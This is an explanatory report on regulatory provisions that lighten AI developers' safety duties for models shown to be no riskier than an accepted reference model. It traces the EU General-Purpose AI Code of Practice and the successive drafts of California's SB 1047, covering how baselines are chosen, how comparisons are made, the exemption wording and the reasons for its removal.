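# Lighter duties for AI models no riskier than an already accepted model

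## What a reference-model provision is and which rules contain one

A reference-model provision relaxes a developer's duties for a new AI model once the developer has shown that the model is no riskier than a named model already accepted. The two main examples are in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and in several 2024 drafts of SB 1047, a California bill on large AI models that never became law. The Code of Practice is a voluntary code of July 2025 that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and its provision applies to the most capable models.

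Suppose a developer has just trained three language models using the same data and methods. The largest took 2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and the two smaller ones took 6 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25. (The figures are invented, but companies commonly sell a model in several sizes.) The developer has put the largest model through every safety test the rules demand, judged its risks acceptable and filed its report. Must it now repeat all of this for each smaller model? A smaller model trained in the same way is usually less capable, so repeating the work seems wasteful. But there can be exceptions, so a regulator will want better evidence than the developer's expectation before waiving the tests.

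The drafter of a reference-model provision must settle five things. The first is the baseline, meaning the model or class of models that a developer may compare against. The developer's own largest model is the obvious candidate, while a competitor's is more doubtful. The second is the comparison, including which tests count and how close the results must be. The third is the relief, since a developer excused from outside testing may still owe the regulator a report. The fourth is who checks the claim, or at least receives it. The fifth is what happens when a baseline model loses its status, since it may turn out to be more dangerous than anyone thought after the developer has released smaller models relying on it.

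Under a reference-model provision, a new model stays inside the regime, but evidence about another model replaces some of the evidence that would otherwise be needed about the new one. Some related rules lighten a developer's duties in other ways. A compute threshold exempts small models without requiring their developers to demonstrate anything. A provider in the EU may contest its model's classification as a systemic risk by pointing to the model's actual capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If it succeeds, it avoids the strictest tier of duties. The Code's safety rules, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, also spare a provider from repeating the parts of a model's own earlier assessment that still hold.

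### Absolute and comparative showings

An absolute showing establishes that a model's risk is acceptable, meaning that it lies below some level fixed in advance. A comparative showing establishes that the risk is no greater than that of a model already accepted. Write R(m) for the risk from a model m and T for the highest acceptable level. The absolute showing is then

R(new) ≤ T,

and the comparative one is

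R(new) ≤ R(reference).

The second inequality implies the first only with a further premise, R(reference) ≤ T, which somebody must have established earlier. The developer can then rely on knowing which risk is larger, without knowing the size of either, but any mistake in the earlier judgment carries over. If testers failed to draw out the full abilities of the largest model in the family, they underestimated R(reference), and even a careful comparison of the small models with it will not reveal the error.

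The Code's ordinary route judges a model's risk in absolute terms. Before release, the provider carries out a full risk assessment: it identifies the large-scale risks from the model, analyses each one and judges whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The analysis must estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be. The provider must judge acceptability against criteria written down beforehand, normally tiers of capability including at least one the model has not reached. It must also allow a safety margin for such things as tests that understate what the model can do. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, though they must do so before deciding to release. T is therefore specific to each company, and a rival's model may have passed against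 a laxer one, so comparisons across companies call for caution.

California's bill also began with an absolute test. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), describes a "positive safety determination", a finding that the developer can "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model has, or comes close to having, the ability to enable catastrophic harm. The developer had to consider whether it could make that finding before training began, when there was no model to test. Experience with earlier, similar models was probably the only evidence that could support the finding at that stage, and the drafts let a developer qualify by comparing its model with another.

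### Why rule-makers want the comparison

Showing that a model's risks are acceptable without comparing it to another model takes skilled staff, time and computing power. For each risk, the Code calls for testers with a doctorate, three years' relevant work or something equivalent, and it suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most risks and test methods. The testers also need enough computing power to repeat long runs, and engineers to find software bugs that make a model look weaker than it is. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model. The Code names four risks that every provider must assess, so the developer with three models needs at least twelve rounds of outside evaluation, one per model per risk, or four if both small models pass the comparison on every risk.

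The eight rounds saved would largely have repeated work already done, which European law gives the drafters a reason to avoid. Under *Article 56* of the AI Act, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, a code's risk-management measures should be proportionate to the risks. The Code's statement of principles applies this by tying the depth of scrutiny and the detail of reporting to the size of the risk.

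Qualified people are also in short supply. If a provider searches early for qualified outside evaluators, e.g. through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none, the Code lets it go ahead without them, but it must allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. Regulators are short of staff too. In a statement the Future of Life Institute published with the safety chapter, the independent experts who chaired its drafting wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would carry these duties, while estimates pointed to hundreds of models above the compute threshold within a few years. They wanted 100 staff in the AI Safety unit of the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. A year later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 staff.

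The essay *Thoughts on SB 1047* describes the exemption in California's bill as one way of aiming the bill's requirements at models that could cause massive harm, and criticizes its removal for raising costs without improving safety. That criticism is right only if the exemption would have applied to the right models. The committee staff who proposed the removal evidently doubted that it would, since the California State Assembly's analysis, *SB 1047*, lists the removal among amendments that "clarify and strengthen" the bill.

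### The European Union's AI Act and its Code

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for models on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risk means large-scale risk that is specific to the most capable models and can spread widely through the products built on them. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, presumes that a model has the capabilities needed for this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. All three models in the example are above this threshold. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and it can move the threshold as technology changes. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines keep a smaller variant in the wider category of general-purpose models if the larger model it came from qualified.

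Four duties follow from systemic-risk status. Under *Article 55*, also in the Future of Life Institute's edition, a provider must

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office; and
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

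The Article gives little detail on how to do any of this, so the Code supplies it. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the Code, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Only its Safety and Security chapter concerns systemic risk. A company that signs the Code, called a Signatory, can rely on it to show that it meets its duties, while a company that doesn't sign must use other adequate means to satisfy the Commission. CSET calls the benefit of signing a "presumption of conformity", which is somewhat too strong, since Article 55 uses that phrase only for formal European standards and says only that providers "may rely on" codes.

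The Code's Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The reference-model provision is in the Code but not in Article 55, so a company that has not signed and wants to rely on a comparison with a reference model would have to persuade the Commission that this is an adequate means of compliance.

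Signatories must always assess four systemic risks, whatever else they find:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, such as help for an attacker who could not otherwise build a weapon;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, i.e. enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks; and
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

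The Code calls the baseline a "safe reference model" and a model that passes the comparison a "similarly safe or safer model". Both labels apply to one systemic risk at a time. One of the small models could therefore count as similarly safe for cyber offence but still need the ordinary treatment for manipulation, for example because extra training on conversation had made it more persuasive. Signatories can be expected to plan for the concept, since the template *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a separate heading for it under risk assessment.

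### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 aimed to prevent several kinds of catastrophe. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 2024 version lists mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million of damage, actions by a model on its own that cause as much damage and would be crimes if a human committed them, and other threats of comparable severity. Under the bill, a model had a "hazardous capability" if it could enable one of these harms and the harm would be significantly harder to cause without it.

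In that version, a covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one that developers could reasonably expect to perform about as well on common benchmarks. The compute threshold is ten times the European one. Only the largest of the three models in the example exceeds it, and the small ones are covered only if their expected performance is similar. California's threshold would thus have left out many of the smaller related models for which a European developer needs a comparison. The exemption mattered more for a very large model that was not dangerous, or for a later large model no more capable than one already cleared. Requirements for developers of covered models without the exemption included a written safety protocol, cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down completely and a yearly certification to a new state body.

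The exemption had been removed from the bill before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill focused on the size and cost of models and could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller, specialised ones. He also objected that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The exemption would have partly answered this second objection by relieving large models that could not cause catastrophic harm. It would not have answered the first, and no comparison between models would address Newsom's main concern, which was whether a system operates in a high-risk setting.

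### Timeline

- **7 February 2024.** Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047, according to LegiScan's bill history, *CA SB1047* (2024). Amendments follow on 20 March and 8 April.
- **April 2024.** A marked-up text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), replaces "positive safety determination" with "limited duty exemption".
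- **21 May 2024.** The California Senate passes the bill with the exemption still in it, as Digital Policy Alert records in *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. An Assembly committee analysis later proposes to remove it.
- **1 August 2024.** The AI Act enters into force, a date that the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) restates.
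- **29 September 2024.** Newsom vetoes SB 1047, which the legislature had passed in August, as Gluck (2024) reports in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*.
- **March 2025.** The drafters of the EU Code release the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), with 16 commitments reserved for providers of systemic-risk models. The final safety chapter has ten.
- **10 July 2025.** The Commission publishes the final Code.
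- **2 August 2025.** The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).
- **2 August 2026.** The AI Office gains its enforcement powers, which the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm WSGR sets out in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Its first formal requests for information go out on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

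## The exemption in California's SB 1047 drafts

Seven versions of SB 1047, from the bill's introduction on 7 February 2024 to the amendments of 5 June, exempted large models that could not enable a catastrophe. A developer could qualify through a finding about its own model alone, or by showing that the model was no more capable than another that already counted as harmless. Legislators reworded both routes during the spring. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the entire exemption.

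### How the wording changed

In February, before the bill reached the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it called the exempt status a "positive safety determination". A developer could claim this status for a covered model if the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. To qualify by comparison, a new model needed "lower performance on all benchmarks" than a suitable baseline, including the benchmarks that helped decide which models the bill covered. The bill required every developer of a covered model to determine before training whether it could claim the status.

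A model can do badly on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and still be strong overall. The February definition of a covered model allowed for this by including models that fell short on a specific benchmark but had similar general capability. The exemption initially did not allow for it. By 8 April, after the hearing in the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the exemption also required that a model "does not have greater general capability" than the baseline.

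In its text of 16 April, the California Legislature renamed the "positive safety determination" a "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall determine" to "may determine", so a developer could now ignore the exemption. The new name was more accurate because the status only reduced a developer's duties, and a developer could train and release a model without it. The old name suggested that somebody had found the model safe and that a model without the determination was unsafe.

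When the Senate passed the bill on 21 May, the definition still had the words "reasonably exclude the possibility", which Digital Policy Alert quotes in its summary. The California Legislature's text of 5 June replaced them with "provide reasonable assurance" and reworded the comparison as a test of "equal or lesser general capability".

| Text | Name of the status | Absolute standard | Comparison with the baseline |
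|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Positive safety determination | "reasonably exclude the possibility" | Lower on all relevant benchmarks |
| 8 April | Positive safety determination | "reasonably exclude the possibility" | Lower on all relevant benchmarks, and no greater general capability |
| 16 April | Limited duty exemption | "reasonably exclude the possibility" | Lower on all relevant benchmarks, and no greater general capability |
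| 5 June | Limited duty exemption | "provide reasonable assurance" | "equal or lesser general capability" |
| Final bill, August | None | None | None |

### The absolute finding

A developer's finding on the absolute route had to hold with "a reasonable margin for safety" and allow for later changes to the model, so testing the model only as it came out of training was not enough. Under the February text, these changes included further training, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards and integration into other software. A hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data) to bring out that capability.

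Write h(m) for the most dangerous thing anyone can get a model m to do, H for the level at which a capability becomes hazardous, and δ for the margin. The developer then had to be confident that

h(m′) ≤ H − δ

for every version m′ that someone might plausibly make from m. For a model whose weights anyone can download, that is a large set of versions, and the developer controls none of them.

The February draft required a developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. That sounds close to ruling the danger out, although "reasonably" softens it. The June draft asked for reasonable assurance instead, and stated that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". A developer that put the remaining chance of a hazardous capability at, say, one in a thousand could have signed the June version with less worry than the February one.

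The June amendments also changed the definition of a hazardous capability, making it circular. In earlier texts, a capability was hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. The June version asked how difficult the harm would be without only those covered models that did not qualify for an exemption, so it assumed that exempt models were still available. Suppose that a model makes a certain cyberattack easy. If the model qualifies for an exemption, attackers are assumed to still have it, so the attack is no harder, the capability is not hazardous, and the model qualifies. If the model doesn't qualify, attackers are assumed not to have it, so the attack is harder, the capability is hazardous, and the model doesn't qualify. The definition gives no way to choose between these two consistent answers. A court would presumably have found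 a sensible reading, but a developer would have had to certify before any court had ruled.

### The comparison with another model

All the versions offered the same two baselines. One was a model outside the bill's coverage that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". The other was a model that itself had the status, so an exempt model could always serve as the baseline for the next one. The baseline did not have to come from the same company, and the drafts did not require its developer's consent. (The phrase "than either of the following" could mean that the new model must be weaker than both, but then a developer with only one suitable baseline could never have qualified.)

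At first, a model outside the bill's coverage would seldom have been useful as a baseline, because a model large enough to be covered is usually more capable than one that is too small, unless its developer used an inefficient method or trained it for a narrow purpose. This changed somewhat in June, when a new definition covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. As computing power became cheaper, some very large models would have fallen outside the bill and could have served as baselines if they were manifestly harmless.

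The condition on benchmarks was very strict if taken literally. Suppose a model is slightly weaker than its baseline and has a 90 percent chance of scoring lower on any one benchmark. If 20 benchmarks are independent, it has a 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, chance of scoring lower on all of them. Real benchmark scores are correlated, so the true figure would be higher, but the condition would still have excluded many models that were plainly no more capable. It was also unclear which benchmarks counted. In its analysis of the March version, the California Senate Judiciary Committee asked who would decide this and found the definition of a covered model unclear.

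The June text most naturally reads as dropping the benchmark condition, because the definition it referred to no longer mentioned benchmarks. That left "general capability", which the bill did not define. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, was to issue guidance by 1 July 2026 on the thresholds and benchmarks for the comparison. The guidance was to take into account how much computing power had been used to train models with and without hazardous capabilities. Until then, each developer would have had to choose its own measure.

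Because exempt models could serve as baselines, exemptions could form a chain. If g(m) is the general capability of a model, and each model in the chain is compared with the one before, then

g(m₃) ≤ g(m₂) ≤ g(m₁),

and the last model is no more capable than the first. With perfect measurement the chain never drifts upward. If each comparison can be wrong by an amount ε, though, a model k steps from the first could exceed it by as much as kε. A careful developer could avoid most of this by comparing its model directly with the first one in the chain, the one whose developer had actually tested for hazardous capabilities. The drafts did not require that.

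The absolute finding concerned a model's most dangerous use, while the comparison concerned its general capability. The comparison included no safety margin of its own, so a developer who used it relied on the margin someone else had allowed for the baseline model. That is reasonable if dangerous capabilities rise and fall with general ones, but much less so for a model with unusual training in, for example, virology.

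### From the first determination to the certificate

Under the text of 5 June a developer went through the following steps:

1. Before training, it could determine that the planned model qualified, after taking account of official guidance and of comparable developers' safety practices.
2. If it did so, it sent the Frontier Model Division a certification, under penalty of perjury, that gave the basis for its conclusion.
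3. If it did not, it put the bill's safeguards in place and then trained the model.
4. After training a model without an exemption, it had to test the model's capabilities and determine whether an exemption now applied.
5. It then certified the answer, again under penalty of perjury, with its methods and results. It had 90 days for this, and no more than 30 days from the model's launch.

In the February text, only the certificate before training was under penalty of perjury. The California Senate Judiciary Committee suggested extending the penalty to the later certificate, and the text of 16 April did so. Perjury requires a statement that the signer knows to be false, so an honest forecast that turned out wrong would not have been perjury.

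The Division would receive these certificates but not approve them. Each year it would review developers' certification reports, publish summarised findings and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, told the Senate committee that large technology companies should not be "grading their own homework" on safety protocols, and asked for audits by the Division or accredited third parties.

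By late March, the bill treated a developer that had claimed the exemption by mistake but in good faith as compliant if it reported the error to the Division within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had the ordinary safeguards in place. The April text added that such an error did not make the exemption "unreasonable", which mattered because an unreasonable exemption gave no protection.

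An exemption was unreasonable if the developer reached the wrong answer because it had ignored foreseeable risks or foreseeable weaknesses in its tests. Under the bill, a risk was foreseeable if, by the time the developer released its model, it had been identified by the developer of a comparable model, the Division, the national standards institute NIST, or a testing body that the Division or NIST cited. A follower therefore could not safely rely on a leader's determination alone. It also had to take into account any later research that found the leader's tests had missed something. The drafts had no express rule on whether a follower lost its exemption when the leader's failed.

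The error rule had a more serious gap. It gave the most protection to developers that found their mistakes early, but only developers without an exemption had to test after training. A developer that had exempted its model in advance had 30 days to report an error and no express duty to look for one, although prudent developers would have tested anyway. If it found an error in the third month, the reporting period would have passed, and it would have had to argue that its original determination was reasonable.

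The Attorney General could sue over violations. The June text capped the civil penalty at 10 percent of the market price of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just above the $100 million minimum. Violations before 2026 carried no such penalty.

### The duties an exempt developer escaped

An exempt developer did not need the safety protocol, the cybersecurity protections, the shutdown capability or the yearly certificate. Under the June text, it also did not have to add safeguards against misuse before release or make the model's actions traceable to it.

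The developer was also exempt from two prohibitions, one on training and one on releasing a model when there was an unreasonable risk that someone could use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. These prohibitions would not have affected a truly harmless model.

The developer of an exempt model still had to re-examine its safety procedures periodically, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and publish a uniform price schedule if it sold access to the model. Whistleblower protections also still applied. The definition of a safety incident left out the theft of an exempt model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so the developer would not have had to tell the state if someone stole them.

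### A developer one year behind

Suppose that a leading developer trains a covered model and finds no hazardous capability in its tests, even after outside experts have fine-tuned it. It certifies this and obtains the exemption. The leader's model scores 82, 74, 65 and 51 on four widely used benchmarks, an average of 68. A year later a second developer plans a model costing $120 million in computing power. Smaller trial runs lead it to expect scores of 79, 71, 66 and 47, an average of 65.75. (All these figures are invented.)

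The second developer does not qualify for the exemption under the April wording, because it expects to beat the leader by one point on the third benchmark and so cannot certify lower performance on all of them. It probably qualifies under the June wording, if the average is a fair measure of general capability. It must know that the leader's model is exempt, and it may need the leader's help to find out, because the bill did not create a public register of exemptions. It then signs its certificate and starts training with none of the bill's safeguards in place.

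Suppose training goes better than expected. Methods improve, so a later developer often gets more out of the same computing power. The finished model scores 81, 76, 70 and 50, an average of 69.25, and the comparison no longer holds. If the developer discovers this in the second week, it reports the error, stops operating the model, secures it and writes a safety protocol. It can then run the tests in that protocol and, if it finds no hazardous capability, qualify through the absolute route. By then it has lost some weeks and paid for the safeguards it had expected to avoid.

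If the leader's tests do reveal a hazardous capability, the leader's model gets no exemption and the follower cannot use it as a baseline. The follower may still compare its own models with an older exempt model, but they will eventually be stronger than that one. Followers could therefore use the comparative route only as long as the models ahead of them remained harmless, which is how such a provision should work.

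### Whether anyone could certify a model before training it

A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce made the best-known objection. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee reported in April, the coalition argued that a developer has to train and test a model to find out whether it is dangerous, but could not begin training until it had found out. The coalition said this put developers in "a perpetual catch-22" and would stop them from training frontier models at all.

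The committee replied that the bill required a developer only to determine *whether* it could make the finding. A developer that could not make it could still train its model under the bill's safeguards, and the committee thought most developers would be in this position. The committee was clearly right about the consequences, and the change from "shall" to "may" two weeks later removed the little doubt that remained. The Chamber still repeated the objection in June in almost the same words.

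The objection about evidence was stronger. A developer at the frontier could hardly have signed an honest certificate before training, because there was no stronger harmless model to compare its own with. Supporters of the exemption had a good reply for developers behind the frontier. Once a leading developer had tested a model and found it harmless, developers training weaker models could rely on that result, so only the few companies with the strongest models would ever have to build the case from scratch.

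This reply depends on how well developers can forecast a model's capabilities. In a statement the committee quotes, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said that average performance is predictably related to computing power, but that performance on any individual task is less predictable. This supports the comparative route insofar as a follower could estimate its model's general capability in advance. But hazardous capabilities are abilities at particular tasks, so they are harder to forecast. A forecast made before training could therefore justify a provisional exemption, with a test afterwards to confirm it, but the drafts did not include that test.

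### Why the Assembly committee deleted the exemption

Assembly committee staff gave two reasons against the exemption in the California Legislature's analysis for the 18 June hearing. They found it confusing that developers were to assess a model before it existed, and quoted the Chamber of Commerce on this point. They also wrote that the bill was based on the idea that advanced models above a certain amount of computing power are inherently risky, so "it makes little sense to fully exempt a subset of these models".

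The complaint about timing does not justify removing the whole exemption. It applies to exemptions claimed before training, but a developer could also qualify afterwards, using test results from the finished model. The committee could have kept that half of the exemption, or required everyone to test after training. It is also odd that an objection from the bill's opponents, who wanted lighter duties, helped to remove the main way of obtaining them.

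The argument from inherent risk is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same analysis, where the staff accept that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless". They wrote that in five years it might make no sense to test such models rigorously. Their remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division change the compute threshold by regulation from 2027. This has an advantage over the exemption, because a public body decides instead of a company with an interest in the answer. But it is slow and treats all models of the same size alike, so a harmless model released in 2026 would have had to meet every duty.

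Security is a better reason to delete the exemption than either reason the committee gave. An exempt developer did not have to guard its model's weights. If the exemption turned out to be a mistake, the error rule made the developer stop operating the model, but this would not have affected any copy stolen in the meantime.

Some supporters of the bill complained that deleting the exemption raised costs without improving safety. They expected the first models above the threshold to be harmless, so exemptions would have been common. The deletion would have raised costs most for developers behind the frontier, who could no longer claim an exemption before training by pointing to a stronger model. But keeping the exemption risked exempting a dangerous model. Suppose that the full duties cost $5 million per model and halve the chance of a $500 million disaster (these figures are again invented).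 Deletion is then worth its cost if the chance of such a disaster from an exempt model is above 2 percent, since 0.5 × 0.02 × $500 million is $5 million. The chance should be far lower for harmless models well behind the frontier, so the critics are probably right about those. The committee's caution is easier to defend for an exempt model close to the frontier, where a disaster could also kill many people.

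### What the final bill required instead

The final bill, which the California Legislature passed on 28 and 29 August, had no equivalent exemption. Before training, every developer of a covered model had to secure it, be able to shut it down, and publish a written safety protocol with only necessary redactions. Before releasing the model or using it for anything but training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm", and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. Annual compliance checks by an outside auditor were to start in 2026, two years earlier than the Assembly committee had proposed in June. A senior officer also had to sign an annual statement to the Attorney General.

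Under these rules, a developer could still argue that its model was too weak to be dangerous, but would now do so in the assessment before release. If the argument was convincing, the developer needed few safeguards against misuse, because the bill required only reasonable care and appropriate measures. The developer still had to pay for the protocol, the security and the audit.

The final text kept two comparisons. A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider whether the developer's safety protocol was better or worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. A developer that had filed its first compliance statement for a covered model did not have to file another when it released a modified copy. Neither provision would have helped the developer one year behind. Because its model was new, the developer owed the full set of duties no matter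 how far the model lagged the leader's.

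## Which models may serve as the baseline in the EU Code

The EU Code is more selective than California's drafts, which let any exempt model serve as the baseline for the next one, no matter who had built it. Under Appendix 2.1 of the Code, a safe reference model must have been on the EU market before the safety chapter came out, or have passed a full risk assessment. The provider relying on it must know enough about how it works, and there must be no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The drafters chose these conditions after trying a much looser rule in December 2024 and a much tighter one in March 2025.

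### Similar models in the second draft

The second draft came out on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) encouraged providers to test a model less deeply if they already knew how "similar models" behaved. Two models were similar if they matched very closely in architecture, training process, data, training compute, benchmark results, deployment and safeguards, among other things. The match had to be so close that most AI safety researchers would expect a very similar risk profile. A provider in doubt could ask the AI Office.

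Nobody was likely to poll AI safety researchers, so a provider would have had to guess what they thought. The definition also failed to cover the most obvious case, a smaller model trained in the same way as a larger one. In the earlier example of three such models, the largest used more than three times as much compute as the middle one and ten times as much as the smallest. Neither smaller model was close enough to the largest to count as "similar", although both were probably less dangerous.

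The draft's rule on outside assessment was more lenient. A provider could skip outside assessment of a given risk if it had the expertise to assess that risk itself and could show that its model posed no more risk than the systemic-risk models already on the EU market. A close match with one of those models was enough to show this, but the provider could use other evidence. Both small models would probably have qualified.

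The baseline for this rule was in effect the whole market, including models that had not passed any assessment under the Code. The draft's recitals treated safe deployment so far as a reason for lighter measures. The rule would have let the most dangerous model on the market set the standard for everyone else. If one company released a model with poor safeguards, an equally dangerous model from another company would count as posing no additional risk.

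### Safely derived models in the third draft

Commenters on the second draft asked what counted as similar and what evidence would show it. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) added a narrower concept, the "safely derived model". A model qualified only if its developer had made it directly from an assessed model, called the "safe originator model". The developer could do this by quantizing the original (storing its weights less precisely so that it costs less to run), distilling it (training another model to imitate it), fine-tuning it or adding safeguards to it.

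Measure II.4.2 set four conditions for the originator:

- it had gone through the Code's risk management process and met the acceptance criteria;
- it was on the market;
- nobody had shown it to have material safety or security flaws, for example through a serious incident that the provider had not dealt with; and
- the provider of the new model had enough insight into it, which the draft assumed for the provider's own models and for fully open-source ones.

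It also had to be reasonable to assume that the derived model was no riskier than the originator. The derived model had to score no higher on general benchmarks and raise no new risk scenarios. Its developer must not have made changes that would foreseeably add dangerous capabilities, alter the model's relevant tendencies or weaken its safeguards.

In return, the provider could reuse the originator's test results instead of repeating the tests, and it did not need outside assessors before release. It also did not have to file an early report on the model's expected capabilities and risks, otherwise due within four weeks of notifying the AI Office that the model met or would meet the systemic-risk criteria. The provider still had to explain in its Model Report why both models met the conditions.

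The drafters kept the concept narrow because they feared that too broad a definition of similar models would "potentially open a big loop-hole", though they did not want providers to repeat work for every version of a model. They asked for critical feedback.

However, the same draft kept a broader rule in Measure II.11.1, which also let a provider skip outside assessment if its model was "similarly safe as or safer than" another systemic-risk model, even if the two were unrelated. The baseline model had to meet nearly the same conditions as an originator, but it did not need to have gone through the Code's process if it was released before 2 May 2025.

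| Third draft | Safely derived model | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to the baseline | Made directly from it | None required |
| Can an older, unassessed model be the baseline? | No | Yes, if on the market before 2 May 2025 |
| Outside assessment before release | Not required | Not required |
| Reuse of the baseline's test results | Yes | Not provided for |
| Early filing on capabilities and risks | Not required | Required |

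The developer with three models would have received all of this relief if it had distilled the two small models from the large one. If it had trained each from scratch, it could have avoided only the outside assessment.

### Reactions to the third draft

In *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, welcomed the effort to avoid duplicated work on derived models. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, went much further and proposed making all outside assessment optional. The Code would encourage such assessment only if a model posed additional risks compared with existing models, its provider lacked the expertise to assess those risks, and qualified assessors were available.

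That proposal would have restored the whole market as the baseline. The submission's main grounds were that the AI Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing, and that there are few expert assessors. The shortage was real, but the drafters had already addressed it by delaying the requirement until November 2025 and letting a provider go ahead without an assessor if it searched and found none. It is hard to see why a provider that could find an assessor should also be free to do without one.

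METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* shows how a company might have applied the new concept. METR wrote this sample policy for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the third draft, and did not present it as ideal or as legally reviewed. Under the sample, a developer that makes minor modifications to an assessed model "may omit some or all" of the policy's processes if the reasons for accepting the original clearly apply to the new version. The third draft offered considerably less relief, because Measure II.4.2 still required the provider to identify the new model's risks and run general benchmarks before reusing anything. A company in a hurry might well have summarised the rule as loosely as METR did.

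### From descent to comparison

In the final chapter of July 2025, the drafters dropped the concept of safely derived models and kept the broader one, now called "similarly safe or safer models". A new model no longer has to be made from its baseline, but it has to pass a comparison based on risk scenarios, benchmark scores and known differences between the two models.

The fact that one model was derived from another is evidence of similarity that benchmarks cannot replace. Quantizing a model teaches it nothing new, so there is good reason to expect the quantized version to behave like the original even in untested situations. Two unrelated models with equal scores may differ in situations the tests did not cover. But a derived model is not guaranteed to be similar to the original, since fine-tuning can teach a model new skills or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

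Requiring a model to descend from the baseline would also have excluded models for no good reason. A small model trained alongside a larger one is usually the safer of the two, whether it is trained from scratch or distilled from the larger one. The drafters were probably right to drop the requirement. A provider can still cite descent as evidence, but the Code gives it no particular weight, and a distantly related model with the right scores can qualify as easily as a quantized copy.

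### On the market before 10 July 2025, or fully assessed

A model meets the first condition if it was first released in the EU ("placed on the market", in the AI Act's terms) before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025. Any other model meets it only if it has gone through the full risk assessment, its risks were judged acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report. The AI Office does not need to have read or approved the report.

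The third draft required every baseline to be on the market, but the final text does not require this of an assessed model. A provider could assess its largest model, send in the report and start comparing smaller models with it before releasing any of them. This is convenient for a company that wants to launch a family of models on one day. But the baseline may then have no record of real use, so the comparison would depend entirely on the provider's assessment.

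For these comparisons, the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter defines a "model" as a single version. Suppose a provider released a model in March 2025 and an improved version under the same name that September. The March version meets the condition because of its release date, but the September version needs an assessment. A provider therefore has to name the exact version it relies on and should preferably keep a copy for later tests.

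### Older models that nobody assessed under the Code

The third draft set the cut-off at 2 May 2025, which was also the AI Act's deadline for the Code. The Code was published ten weeks late, and its final version uses the publication date as the cut-off, so the exception also covers models released in between.

It covers all the frontier models of mid-2025. CSET lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models with systemic risk. In July 2025 the chairs of the safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. All these models meet the first condition without any assessment under the Code.

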